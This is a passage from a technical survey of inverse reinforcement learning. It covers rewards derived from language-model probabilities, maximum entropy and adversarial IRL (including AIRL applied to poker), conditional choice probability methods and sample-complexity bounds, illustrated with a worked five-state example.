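The average is good for a method that needs no training, though its lead over the best trained model is only 0.1 points and comes from the chat category. Both trained models do better in maths and code. On the hard pairs, the new reward does no better than guessing. The underlying model is instruction-tuned, and instruction tuning often involves preference data, so the result may not reflect next-token training alone.

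In their tests, Li, Xu and colleagues also depart from the theory by giving later tokens less weight instead of adding up the token rewards equally. In the RM-Bench test, the weight falls by 7% per token until it reaches 0.03, after about 50 tokens. In their other tests, it falls by 5% per token with no lower limit, so the first 50 tokens carry about 92% of the weight in a long response. With unequal weights, which the proofs do not cover, the intermediate values no longer cancel, and the score depends on the arbitrary level of the logits.

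The reward also depends on the instructions in the prompt. With a system prompt describing academic preferences, the reward matched 77% of the academic choices in a dataset of preferences from four domains, compared with 30% with an entertainment prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a user can adjust the reward without retraining. But because the reward changes with the prompt, the method does not recover one fixed goal from the model.

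They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward computed from the model's own probabilities before this training. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The gain was 10.7 points on Minerva and 1.4 on AIME 2024.

The closed form helps explain how such a gain can arise. A soft-optimal agent with the unweighted reward and the same temperature would be the original model, but an agent that maximises this reward without the entropy bonus gives the most probable response to each prompt. Training therefore pushes the model towards answers it already favours, which can help if random choices were causing mistakes. In Li, Xu and colleagues' printed example, the original model drifts into writing Python code and fails to solve the problem, while the trained model answers it clearly. They compared the trained model only with the original,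 so the experiment does not show whether another way of reducing randomness would have worked as well.

Li, Xu and colleagues' theory offers limited support for the claim that training reduces the model's shortfall relative to the expert. They prove that the original model's shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the response length, while the trained model's is at most proportional to the length itself. These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller shortfall. Both also depend on the largest error in any token's log-probability, including tokens that hardly ever occur. A related bound on the discrepancy in the preference between two responses is 2.5 for 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, although the discrepancy can never exceed 1. They also warn that training a model on its own reward could amplify biases from its training data.

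Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, address the problem of length. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a reward made of them favours short responses. They fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 demonstrations and used the reward

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{final}}(a|s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a|s)$$

where $\pi_{\text{half}}$ is the same model halfway through fine-tuning. A token now earns a positive reward if the second half of the training made it more likely. In one worked example, they changed a multiplier of 1.2 to 2.2 in a solution to a pay problem, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit.

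Reinforcement learning with this reward improved all four models. On three benchmarks, GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the new responses to those of the fine-tuned models in 55% to 67% of comparisons. When Li, Vu and colleagues used $\log\pi_{\text{final}}$ alone, the figure fell to between 40% and 51%, so most of the models got worse. Adding the values back, as in the formula of Li, Xu and colleagues, gave 52% to 64%. By the theory of shaping, these last two rewards should have the same best policy, but their results differed considerably.

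Subtracting the halfway model's log-probabilities changes the total reward of whole responses, so the more successful reward falls outside the family that the closed form describes. It fits an expert that is penalised for departing from the halfway model instead of one that receives a bonus for randomness. It is useful for training, but the fine-tuned model is not soft-optimal under it in the original sense.

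Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy. To prove this, they add a strongly convex penalty on the reward, but the reward at the solution is then whichever minimises the penalty, regardless of what the expert did. If the penalty is on squared rewards, that reward is zero everywhere. The bound is therefore little evidence of how accurately the method recovers an expert's preferences.

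### If the expert is not soft-optimal or its temperature is unknown

The closed form returns a reward even when its main assumption is false, because every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability is soft-optimal for some reward. Suppose an otherwise optimal expert picks its action at random 20% of the time, perhaps through inattention. It then takes the better action 90% of the time at both A and C. The formula therefore assigns equally strong preferences to the two choices, even if the choice at A matters a hundred times more to the expert. If an optimal expert never acts at random, the failure is obvious, because the formula takes the logarithm of a zero probability, which is minus infinity.

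For language models, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal demonstrations among the assumptions behind the method of Li, Xu and colleagues. Text from many writers can violate the assumption of a single soft-optimal expert even if each writer is consistent. If half of them always write "colour" and the other half "color", the model gives each spelling a probability of about 50%. The formula then implies indifference between the spellings, although every writer has a firm preference. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for neurons in language models that predict value, presents the soft-optimal equations only as motivation for an idealised case.

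An unknown temperature causes a more limited problem. The probabilities determine only the ratio $r/\lambda$, so if the true temperature is 2, rewards computed with a temperature of 1 are half their true size. This doesn't affect predictions about the same expert at the same temperature, but it matters when a learner compares two experts, because the more decisive one will appear to care more. It also matters when the learner combines the result with rewards in known units, such as the cost of an engine. A temperature that varies between states is worse, because it distorts the relative strength of preferences. An expert who is careful at A and careless at C will seem to care less about the choice at C than it does.

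A learner with a candidate reward can test it without knowing the temperature. The original reward in the five-state example, 1 in B, 0.5 in D and 0 elsewhere, gives the expert's 75% chance of choosing D at C if $\lambda$ is about 4.1. At that temperature, the expert should go left at A 72% of the time, not its actual 90%. No single temperature fits both choices, so the new expert is either pursuing a different reward or not soft-optimal.

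## Randomising expert, only trajectories available: maximum entropy and adversarial methods

The closed form needs the exact probability of every action in every state, which recorded trajectories do not provide. Maximum entropy IRL instead searches for the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. For each candidate reward, it calculates how a soft-optimal expert would behave and how probable the trajectories would be under that behaviour.

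The method comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their aim was to settle which of the many behaviours with the same feature expectations the learner should adopt. Among all the distributions over paths that match the expert's average features, they take the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference that the features do not require. If the dynamics are deterministic, the probability of a path $\tau$ with feature totals $f_\tau$ is

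$$P(\tau|\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp(\theta\cdot f_\tau)$$

where $\theta$ contains the reward weights and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7.

This describes the same soft-optimal expert as before, but in terms of whole paths. The five-state example has three paths from A. With a reward of zero everywhere and no discounting, each path has a probability of one third, so the agent goes left a third of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, it goes left 34.9% of the time, as it did for any constant reward.

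Besides the trajectories, the learner needs:

- features for the reward, or a neural network that computes the reward from the state and action
- the dynamics, or a simulator in which it can try out policies
- the distribution of starting states
- the discount factor

It does not need a separate list of rival policies, because the model gives every possible path some probability.

### The likelihood and its gradient

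*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives a short expression for the average log-likelihood of the recordings. Apart from terms that do not depend on the reward, it is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right]-V_\theta(s_0)$$

The first term is the expert's return under the candidate reward, and $V_\theta(s_0)$ is the soft value of the starting state. If $\gamma$ is below 1, later choices count for less than they would in an ordinary likelihood. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward everywhere raises both terms by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and leaves the likelihood unchanged. The likelihood improves only when a change in the reward raises the return of the expert's paths more than that of the alternatives.

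For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the expert's feature expectations minus the model's:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=\mu_E-\mu_\theta$$

The learner computes $\mu_E$ once, from the recordings. In every round it then applies the soft Bellman equations until the values settle, follows the resulting policy forward from the starting states to get $\mu_\theta$, and moves the weights a small step in the direction of $\mu_E - \mu_\theta$. When this difference reaches zero, the model matches the expert's feature expectations, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies. Their projection method uses a similar difference as the reward, so the reward shrinks to zero as the learner improves. Here the differences accumulate in the weights, so the reward remains even when the difference is zero.

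With a neural network, the gradient of the network's output replaces the features. The maximum entropy argument no longer covers this case, though the *Primer* reports that the method seems to work well in practice.

### The first step from zero reward

Take the expert that goes left at A 90% of the time and chooses D at C 75% of the time. Let the features be the discounted numbers of visits to each state, so that the weights are the rewards of the states, and suppose there are enough recordings to give the expert's averages accurately. Starting from a reward of zero everywhere, the first gradient is the third row of this table:

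| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's visits | 1 | 8.10 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Model's visits at zero reward | 1 | 3.14 | 0.59 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Difference | 0 | +4.96 | −0.50 | −2.03 | −2.43 |
| Reward after many steps | 0 | 0.23 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.17 |

B gains because the expert goes there far more often than the model does. D and E both lose, but E loses more because the randomising expert sometimes goes right and then prefers D, so D already ranks above E. Trajectories from an optimal expert could not provide this ranking. That expert never went right, so the gradient would have been −2.64 for both D and E, and further steps would never have separated them.

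With a step size of 0.03, the model's probability of going left rises from 35% to 78%, and its probability of choosing D at C rises from 50% to 53%. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of going left would rise to 99.7%, and later steps would have to lower it. The process settles on the rewards in the last row, which reproduce the expert's probabilities of 90% and 75%. If someone closes the road to B, an agent that maximises these rewards goes to D.

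The log-likelihood rises from −1.05 to −0.38 during fitting. Every constant reward scores −1.05, the same as the zero reward, so the learner can rule out these degenerate rewards from the recordings alone, without imposing a margin.

The maximum entropy principle leads to a unique distribution over paths, but the reward is unique only if the features are independent enough. The statement in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) that the principle leads to a unique reward therefore does not always hold. In the example, the features are not independent enough, since every path visits A once and has a discounted total of 10 visits. A reward of 0.383 in B, 0.122 in D and 0 elsewhere has the same likelihood as the one in the table. The learner finds the one in the table because it started from zero, and gradient steps from zero lead to the reward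 with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit equally well. A different starting point could lead to a different reward from the same data.

If the expert is optimal and every recording goes left, the model can always fit a little better by making B even more attractive, so the rewards grow without limit. The same happens at C if the few recordings that reach it all continue to D. In practice the user has to stop fitting early or penalise large weights.

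### Random dynamics

When actions have random outcomes, the 2008 method multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its transitions. Ziebart and colleagues present this as an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. The formula makes outcomes that lead to high reward more likely than they really are, as if the agent could influence chance.

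An expert might face a single choice between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 5 half the time and −100 otherwise. The safe path has a weight of $e^1$, about 2.7. The winning path has a weight of $\tfrac12e^5$, about 74, and the losing path has a weight close to zero. The model therefore gives the winning path a probability of 96%, although even an expert who always gambled would win only half the time. If the expert declines the gamble, a learner that fits this model has to infer that the prize is worth little, when the expert may just be avoiding the loss.

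Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced the version that avoids this. The entropy of a whole path is the entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy of the environment's responses, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the choices, each one given what the agent knows when it makes it:

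$$H=\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\right]$$

Maximising this subject to the same feature constraints gives the soft Bellman equations, which average over outcomes before comparing actions. The gamble then has a value of −47.5, so the soft-optimal agent almost never takes it. With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, the two versions agree.

Snoswell and colleagues later justified the original model more firmly by showing that, among the distributions over paths that match the expert's features, it is the closest to the environment's own dynamics. They also found that the published algorithms only approximate the gradient when the dynamics are random, which Ziebart confirmed to them. They report better reward learning with an exact algorithm. An exact gradient does not remove the problem with the gamble, which comes from the model itself, so the causal form is the better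 choice for an expert who faces real risks.

### Does the likelihood only reward what is frequent?

A method based on likelihood might assign a high reward to whatever the expert does most, and so fail to separate the expert's goals from its circumstances. We can test this by making the expert fail often.

Suppose that going left at A reaches B only 20% of the time and otherwise leads to C, while going right always leads to C. The expert still goes left 90% of the time and picks D over E 75% of the time. It now makes 4.98 discounted visits to D and only 1.62 to B. Starting from zero reward, the first gradient is +0.78 for B, −0.08 for C, +1.31 for D and −2.01 for E, so after one step the most visited state does have the highest reward.

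Later steps reverse this. The rewards settle at 0.92 for B, −0.09 for C, −0.35 for D and −0.48 for E. This expert usually goes left, although left fails four times out of five. If D were the better destination, a soft-optimal agent would usually go right, the surest way to reach D. Only a large advantage for B explains the expert's behaviour, and the inferred gap between the values of B and C is five times as large as it was when every move succeeded.

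So the objection holds for a learner that stops after one step, but not for one that runs to convergence with the right dynamics. The inferred reward depends on how often the expert visits a state compared with an agent that has the candidate reward and faces the same environment. State A therefore receives no reward for being on every path. But if the learner wrongly assumes that every move succeeds, it can match the expert's visits only with an agent that goes left 18% of the time, and it will infer that the expert prefers the route through C.

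Part of the objection still applies even when the dynamics are right. Snoswell and colleagues show that, for paths of equal length, the maximum entropy model amounts to staying as close as possible to an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. Whether a behaviour looks unusually frequent therefore depends on how the environment divides behaviour into actions. If A in the original example had a second button that also led to B, and the expert pressed each of the two 45% of the time, the inferred advantage of going to B over going right would fall from 2.20 to 1.50, even though the expert would reach B as often as before.

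The method also wrongly attributes regularities in behaviour to the reward when the model leaves out their real cause. If a bridge is closed but the learner's map shows it as open, drivers who never cross it will seem to dislike bridges.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, each a state, and the dynamics were deterministic. The reward used 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After discarding trips that were too short, too noisy or too circular, the researchers trained on 20% of the remaining ones and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination:

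| Method | Average distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% correct | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action-based model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Action-based model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

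The improvement over maximum margin planning fits the theory, because drivers are inconsistent and a margin method has difficulty when no single reward makes all the recorded routes clearly better than the alternatives. The lead over the action-based model is statistically significant but only about one percentage point in shared distance. To save time, the researchers considered only a fixed set of reasonably good paths during training, so the model did not have to learn why drivers avoid absurd detours. The drivers' true reward is unknown, so the test measures only prediction.

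### Bayesian IRL

The action-based model in this comparison is also the likelihood that Ziebart and colleagues attribute to Bayesian IRL, citing work by Ramachandran and Amir from 2007. It assumes that the expert picks each action with probability

$$P(a|s,R)\propto\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)\big)$$

where $Q^*$ is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. A soft-optimal expert expects to keep randomising, whereas this one values each action as if it would make no further random choices. At zero reward it goes left at A half the time, because it compares two actions instead of three paths. Ziebart and colleagues criticise this model because routes with the same reward can have different probabilities, depending on how many side roads branch off along the way. Their taxi results give modest support to that criticism.

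Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Its likelihood requires the recorded states and actions, plus the dynamics and discount factor needed to compute $Q^*$. The prior is a distribution over rewards that the user chooses beforehand, without using the recordings. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, which shows directly which parts of the reward the recordings leave undetermined. The method requires a lot of computation, and according to the *Primer*, researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments, such as small discrete ones.

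The treatment of near-constant rewards depends on the prior. If the five rewards in the example are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the chance that all five lie within 0.1 of each other is about 3 in 100,000, so this prior almost rules out a near-constant reward before the learner sees any data. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero instead has its highest density at the all-zero reward, so with few recordings the single most probable reward is close to constant. Once there are enough recordings of uneven choices, the likelihood favours other rewards, as it does in maximum entropy IRL.

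### From the dynamics to a classifier

The form of maximum entropy IRL described so far has to solve a planning problem in every round, which is impractical for a robot with continuous joint angles or when no table of transition probabilities exists. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates the model's half of the gradient from simulated paths. A separate policy generates the paths, and each path is weighted by its exponentiated reward divided by its probability under that policy. A few steps of reinforcement learning per round keep the policy close to the current model, so the weights do not become too uneven.

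Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in the same year, does not use these weights. It trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's steps from the expert's, and rewards the learner for steps that the classifier classifies as the expert's. The learner's current behaviour is the alternative against which the expert is compared, as the rival policies are in the margin methods. GAIL needs the expert's trajectories and a simulator as input.

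If $\rho_E(s,a)$ and $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ are the frequencies with which the expert and the learner take action $a$ in state $s$, the best possible classifier outputs

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

If the learner in the five-state example behaves like the model at zero reward, the classifier gives 0.72 for going left at A, 0.13 for going right, 0.19 for going from C to D and 0.07 for going from C to E. The learner therefore gets more reward for going left than right, and slightly more for going to D than to E.

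As the learner improves, these differences shrink, and the classifier contains less information about what the expert wants. Once the learner's behaviour matches the expert's, the two frequencies are equal for every step, so the best classifier outputs 1/2 everywhere and the reward $-\log(1-D)$ is constant. GAIL can thus end with a good policy and a degenerate reward.

### How AIRL tries to keep the reward

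Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine presented in 2018, builds the learner's own action probabilities into the classifier:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a|s)}$$

Only $f$ is trainable here. The learner receives $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)$, the learned reward plus an entropy bonus. When the learner matches the expert, the best classifier again outputs 1/2 and this training signal is zero. But that output requires $f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a|s)$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, so $f$ does not become constant.

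In the example, $f$ ends at the rewards that the closed form gives when the free function $\nu$ is zero. This version of AIRL therefore keeps a reward, but that reward contains no information beyond the policy.

A second version separates the goal from the shaping. It requires

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

and keeps only $g$ as the reward. The *Primer* proves that at the optimum $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the soft value function plus a constant. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the dynamics are deterministic, and that links of the kind Cao and colleagues define connect all the states, which they do not in the five-state example.

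The last condition also fails in some ordinary environments. Suppose a grid is coloured like a checkerboard and every move goes to a neighbouring square. The squares reachable in one move from a white square are all black, so no chain of links joins the two colours. Adding an action that keeps the agent in place fixes this. In the *Primer*, Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard robot-control benchmarks or Atari games meet the condition.

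Training may also fail to reach the optimum. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, without discounting and with deterministic dynamics, a classifier step has the same direction as a maximum entropy gradient step if $f$ and the learner's policy already correspond to the same reward, but this is not guaranteed during training. The result helps explain why AIRL often works, but does not prove that it converges.

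### AIRL at the poker table

Recent work has encountered the fading signal in practice. In *Hybrid-AIRL*, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) applied AIRL to two-player limit Texas hold'em, using more than a million state-action pairs recorded from online games between strong players. They then used a standard algorithm (a deep Q-network) to train one agent on the reward AIRL had learned and another on the actual winnings, and had the two play each other. The agent trained on AIRL's reward lost 693 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 34), when professionals consider a margin of 50 sizeable.

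Their own method, H-AIRL, also trains the learner to copy the expert's recorded actions directly. The learner therefore resembles the expert early on, and the classifier has little to tell them apart by. To counter this, they add noise to the learner's actions before passing them to the classifier, and reduce the noise across each batch of examples without removing it entirely. An agent trained on the resulting reward won 0.096 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.014.

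Tests on MountainCar, the hill-climbing task that Ng and Russell also used, suggest what AIRL and copying each contribute. The reward from plain AIRL strongly favoured pushing right, so an agent trained on it never learned to rock back and forth to gain speed. Giving copying a small weight, about 0.1, improved the learner considerably. Copying alone made the results worse, because the learner was no longer trained against the classifier, and the classifier no longer learned a meaningful reward. The weight that gave the best learner was not always the one that gave the best reward for training a new agent.

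H-AIRL can also use the true rewards of the expert's steps when they are available, and giving them moderate weight helped in MountainCar. With these rewards as input, the problem is no longer pure IRL. The poker experiment did not use them, so its result is more relevant here.

Even so, winning chips shows that the reward is useful for training, but not that it is what the players valued. The opponent was a default agent from a software library. The poker results also include no agent that only copied the players' actions, so they do not show how much the learned reward adds to copying. The recordings omit folding because players who fold never reveal their cards, so neither method could learn from them when an expert folds.

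Both methods used the version of AIRL without the separate $g$, because Silue and colleagues considered the next state unavailable in many settings that lack a faithful simulator. They acknowledge that their reward therefore has no guarantee if the dynamics change.

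## Estimating the policy from trajectories first, and how much data that takes

A learner that has only trajectories can still use a method designed for a known policy if it first estimates the policy from the recordings. The simplest way is to count. If the recordings contain $n(s)$ visits to state $s$, and the expert took action $a$ on $n(s,a)$ of them, the estimated probability is

$$\hat\pi(a|s)=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}$$

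The learner then treats the estimated policy as the expert's. For a soft-optimal expert, it puts the logarithms of the estimated probabilities into the closed form. For an optimal expert, a single visit to a state reveals the expert's action there, and the learner can pass the observed actions to the linear program. In general, the learner still needs the dynamics and the discount factor.

### Conditional choice probabilities

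Economists have estimated the policy first since Hotz and Miller proposed doing so in 1993. Their method first estimates conditional choice probabilities, which are the probabilities that a person takes a given action in a given state. It then estimates the utilities (economists' term for rewards).

Their method is a less compute-intensive alternative to Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm from the late 1980s. Rust's algorithm solves the whole decision problem for one candidate utility function, computes the likelihood of the observed choices, adjusts the utilities and starts again. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that Rust's algorithm is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Both algorithms follow the same gradient and have to plan again every time the reward changes.

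Hotz and Miller avoid this repeated planning by using the estimated policy to predict what the expert will do later. For a candidate reward $r_\theta$, the values are

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\hat\pi(a'|s')\big[Q_\theta(s',a')-\log\hat\pi(a'|s')\big]$$

The estimated policy stays fixed while the reward changes, so these equations are linear in the reward. The learner can compute once how often the estimated policy would visit each state after each action, then get the values for any new reward by multiplying matrices. The predicted probability of each action is proportional to $\exp Q_\theta(s,a)$, and the learner adjusts $\theta$ until the predictions fit the recorded choices.

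The reward here usually has fewer parameters than there are estimated probabilities, so recordings from one state can correct a poor estimate in another. Putting the estimated probabilities straight into the closed form doesn't allow this correction, because it reproduces them exactly, including their errors.

The values are approximate because the estimated policy differs slightly from the one that the fitted reward implies. Aguirregabiria and Mira's nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm (2002) reduces this error by repeatedly replacing the estimated policy with the fitted one and fitting the reward again. It usually converges in fewer than ten rounds, and it reaches the same answer as the nested fixed-point algorithm if the first estimate is close enough to the true policy.

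### Faster, but often with more data

Sanghvi and colleagues timed three of these methods on a discretised version of the mountain-car task and on Objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects. The table gives the training time in seconds:

| Task | States | Maximum causal entropy IRL | Nested pseudo-likelihood | Conditional choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 10,000 | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |
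| Objectworld, four colours | 256 | 32 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Objectworld, four colours | 1,024 | 472 | 30 | 11 |
| Objectworld, four colours | 4,096 | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |

On Objectworld, the speed advantage grows with the number of states, from 13 times to 103 times for conditional choice probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (Sharma, Kitani and Groeger, 2017) had earlier reported a speed-up of up to five times over maximum entropy IRL, with no loss in reward quality.

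The amount of data the faster methods need depends on the features. On a grid with obstacles, Sanghvi and colleagues used three features that many states share: whether a state lies on a path, contains an obstacle or is the goal. Maximum causal entropy IRL uses the trajectories only to estimate the expert's average features, and a few were enough for that. The other two methods, which also need the choice probabilities in individual states, did poorly with few trajectories and caught up as the number grew.

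In mountain car, every state had its own feature, so data from one state gave no information about another. All three methods did badly with little data and reached similar results at about 400 trajectories. On Objectworld, where the reward was a neural network, they also performed similarly at every amount of data. Sanghvi and colleagues recommend the faster methods whenever the methods perform equally, even if they all perform poorly. But saving time helps little when the learned reward is poor, so the faster methods are mainly useful for large problems with many recorded trajectories.

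### A state the expert rarely reaches

One expert in the five-state example goes left at A 90% of the time and chooses D at C 75% of the time. Ten trajectories from A all miss C with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. When that happens, the learner has no estimate for the choice at C and estimates the probability of going right at A as zero.

If exactly one trajectory reaches C, the estimated probability of D is either 0 or 1. The logarithm for the unobserved action is then minus infinity, and so is the reward that the closed form gives that action. The rewards are finite only if the trajectories include both a move to D and a move to E, and a sample of ten trajectories includes both only 11% of the time.

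With 100 trajectories, the expert reaches C about ten times, so the standard error of the estimated probability of D is about 0.14. The inferred difference in action values, which should be 1.10, has a standard error of about 0.73. There is also an 8% chance that none of the trajectories ends in E. Reducing the standard error of the probability to 0.05 takes about 750 trajectories for the choice at C and 36 for the choice at A.

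Hotz and Miller's method handles a zero probability better, because its equations multiply each logarithm by the probability itself, and the product is zero. Suppose the only recorded visit to C continues to D. The estimated policy then always chooses D at C, and the value of C computed for the correct reward is too low by $-\log0.75$, or 0.29, which is tolerable. But if D and E have separate weights, fitting the choice at C still lowers the reward in E without limit, as it does in maximum entropy IRL.

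A learner that can choose where the expert starts needs far fewer demonstrations. In the example, 75 demonstrations that start at C are as informative about the choice there as 750 that start at A. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, develop a method for choosing the start when the expert randomises. The learner knows the dynamics and how strongly the expert randomises, and it keeps a probability distribution over rewards. It requests the demonstration that it expects to be most informative about where its own policy makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward. The paper also proves a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed for a policy that, with high probability, is close to optimal.

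Requesting demonstrations where the expert is least predictable can fail, because an expert with two equally good actions stays unpredictable no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees. Bajgar and colleagues show that on a grid with a "jail" that no agent can leave, an earlier method can keep requesting demonstrations from a state where it learns nothing.

### What smoothing assumes

When more demonstrations are unavailable, the usual remedy for zero probabilities is to add a small number $\alpha$ to every count. With $k$ actions in a state, the estimate becomes

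$$\hat\pi(a|s)=\frac{n(s,a)+\alpha}{n(s)+k\alpha}$$

All the logarithms are now finite, but when a state has only a few visits, the result depends heavily on $\alpha$. If the only visit to C continues to D, the estimated probability of D is 67% when $\alpha$ is 1 and 92% when $\alpha$ is 0.1. The inferred difference in value between D and E is 0.69 in the first case and 2.40 in the second.

In a state with no visits, the formula makes every action equally likely, whatever $\alpha$ is. For a soft-optimal expert, this estimate implies that the expert is indifferent between the actions there.

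Smoothing can also hide the fact that an expert never randomises. If 100 recordings all go left at A and $\alpha$ is 1, the inferred advantage of going left is 4.6. With 1,000 recordings it is 6.9, although the expert's preferences are the same. A user who compares two experts should therefore check that a stronger inferred preference isn't just the result of a larger dataset.

The learner can instead fit a classifier that predicts the expert's action from features of the state. For states missing from the trajectories, the classifier generalizes from the expert's choices in similar states, which is accurate only if the expert acts similarly in all of them.

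### How many samples the feasible set requires

The figures for the example describe one small problem. General results about how much data is needed first require a definition of success. Most of these results concern an optimal expert, and Bajgar and colleagues point out that one visit to each state is then enough to learn the expert's action there.

In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) ask the learner to estimate the whole feasible reward set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every reward in either the true set or the estimated set must be within $\epsilon$ of some reward in the other at every state, action and step. Episodes have $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may depend on the state, the action and the step.

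Their main theorem assumes that the expert's policy is given. The learner spends its samples on the dynamics, and it can query any action in any state without having to travel there. (An extension covers an unknown policy, for which the learner also queries the expert.) Even under these generous conditions, some problems require an expected number of samples of at least

$$\frac{1}{1024}\cdot\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac12\log\frac1\delta+\frac15S\right)$$

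Each factor has a separate cause:

- $SA$ appears because every action in every state has its own unknown outcome probabilities.
- $H^2/\epsilon^2$ appears because an error in one probability can affect the rewards of up to $H$ later steps. The learner therefore needs the probabilities to within about $\epsilon/H$, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of that accuracy.
- The third factor of $H$ appears because the dynamics may differ at every step. It disappears if they stay the same.
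- $\log(1/\delta)$ is the cost of confidence. In the hard case for this term, one unknown action is slightly more likely than the others to reach a particular state, and the learner has to find out which.
- The $S$ inside the brackets comes from estimating a whole set. To be accurate for every reward in it, the learner needs the full distribution over next states.

The theorem applies to problems with at least 9 states, 2 actions and 12 steps, and to $\delta$ of at most 1/32. For the smallest of these problems, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 10,700 samples. Sampling every action in every state equally often achieves the bound up to logarithmic factors. Choosing samples more cleverly therefore cannot help much in the worst case, though a particular problem may be much easier.

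The guarantee depends on letting the reward vary freely between states, actions and steps. Metelli and colleagues show that it fails for rewards of the form $R(s)$, for rewards that must stay the same at every step, and for rewards that must give the expert a minimum margin. For example, suppose the expert's action leads to state X with probability just above one half and otherwise to state Y, while the alternative leads to each with probability one half. Under a reward $R(s)$, X must be at least as good as Y. But if the learner estimates the expert's probability of reaching X at just below one half, the estimated dynamics imply that Y must be at least as good as X. The estimated set of compatible rewards therefore remains far from the true set, however small the error in the dynamics.

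### When one state changes the whole set

In a large state space, a learner cannot visit every state, so it needs to generalise through features. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove that the number of expert queries needed to estimate the feasible set must still grow at least in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the rewards and dynamics are both linear in a few known features and the learner can query a deterministic expert in any state.

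A one-step problem with 1,000 equally likely starting states shows why. In each state the expert presses a green or a red button. The only feature is 1 for green and −1 for red, and the reward is this feature multiplied by a weight $\theta$ between −1 and 1. If the expert presses green in every state, any $\theta$ from 0 to 1 fits. If it presses red in one state and green in the rest, the red state requires $\theta\le0$ and the green states require $\theta\ge0$, so only $\theta=0$ fits.

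Changing one action has therefore reduced the set from a continuum of rewards to a single, degenerate one. A learner that has queried 900 states and seen only green cannot tell which of the two sets is correct. Lazzati and colleagues show more generally that only the zero reward fits if no flat boundary can separate the features of the expert's actions from those of the alternatives at any step.

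The obstacle disappears if the policy is given. With $d$ features, their algorithm then needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^5d}{\epsilon^2}\left(d+\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

episodes of exploration to learn about the dynamics, up to logarithmic factors, and the number of states no longer matters. For this definition of success, a given policy is much more valuable than the right to query one.

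### Recordings that leave gaps

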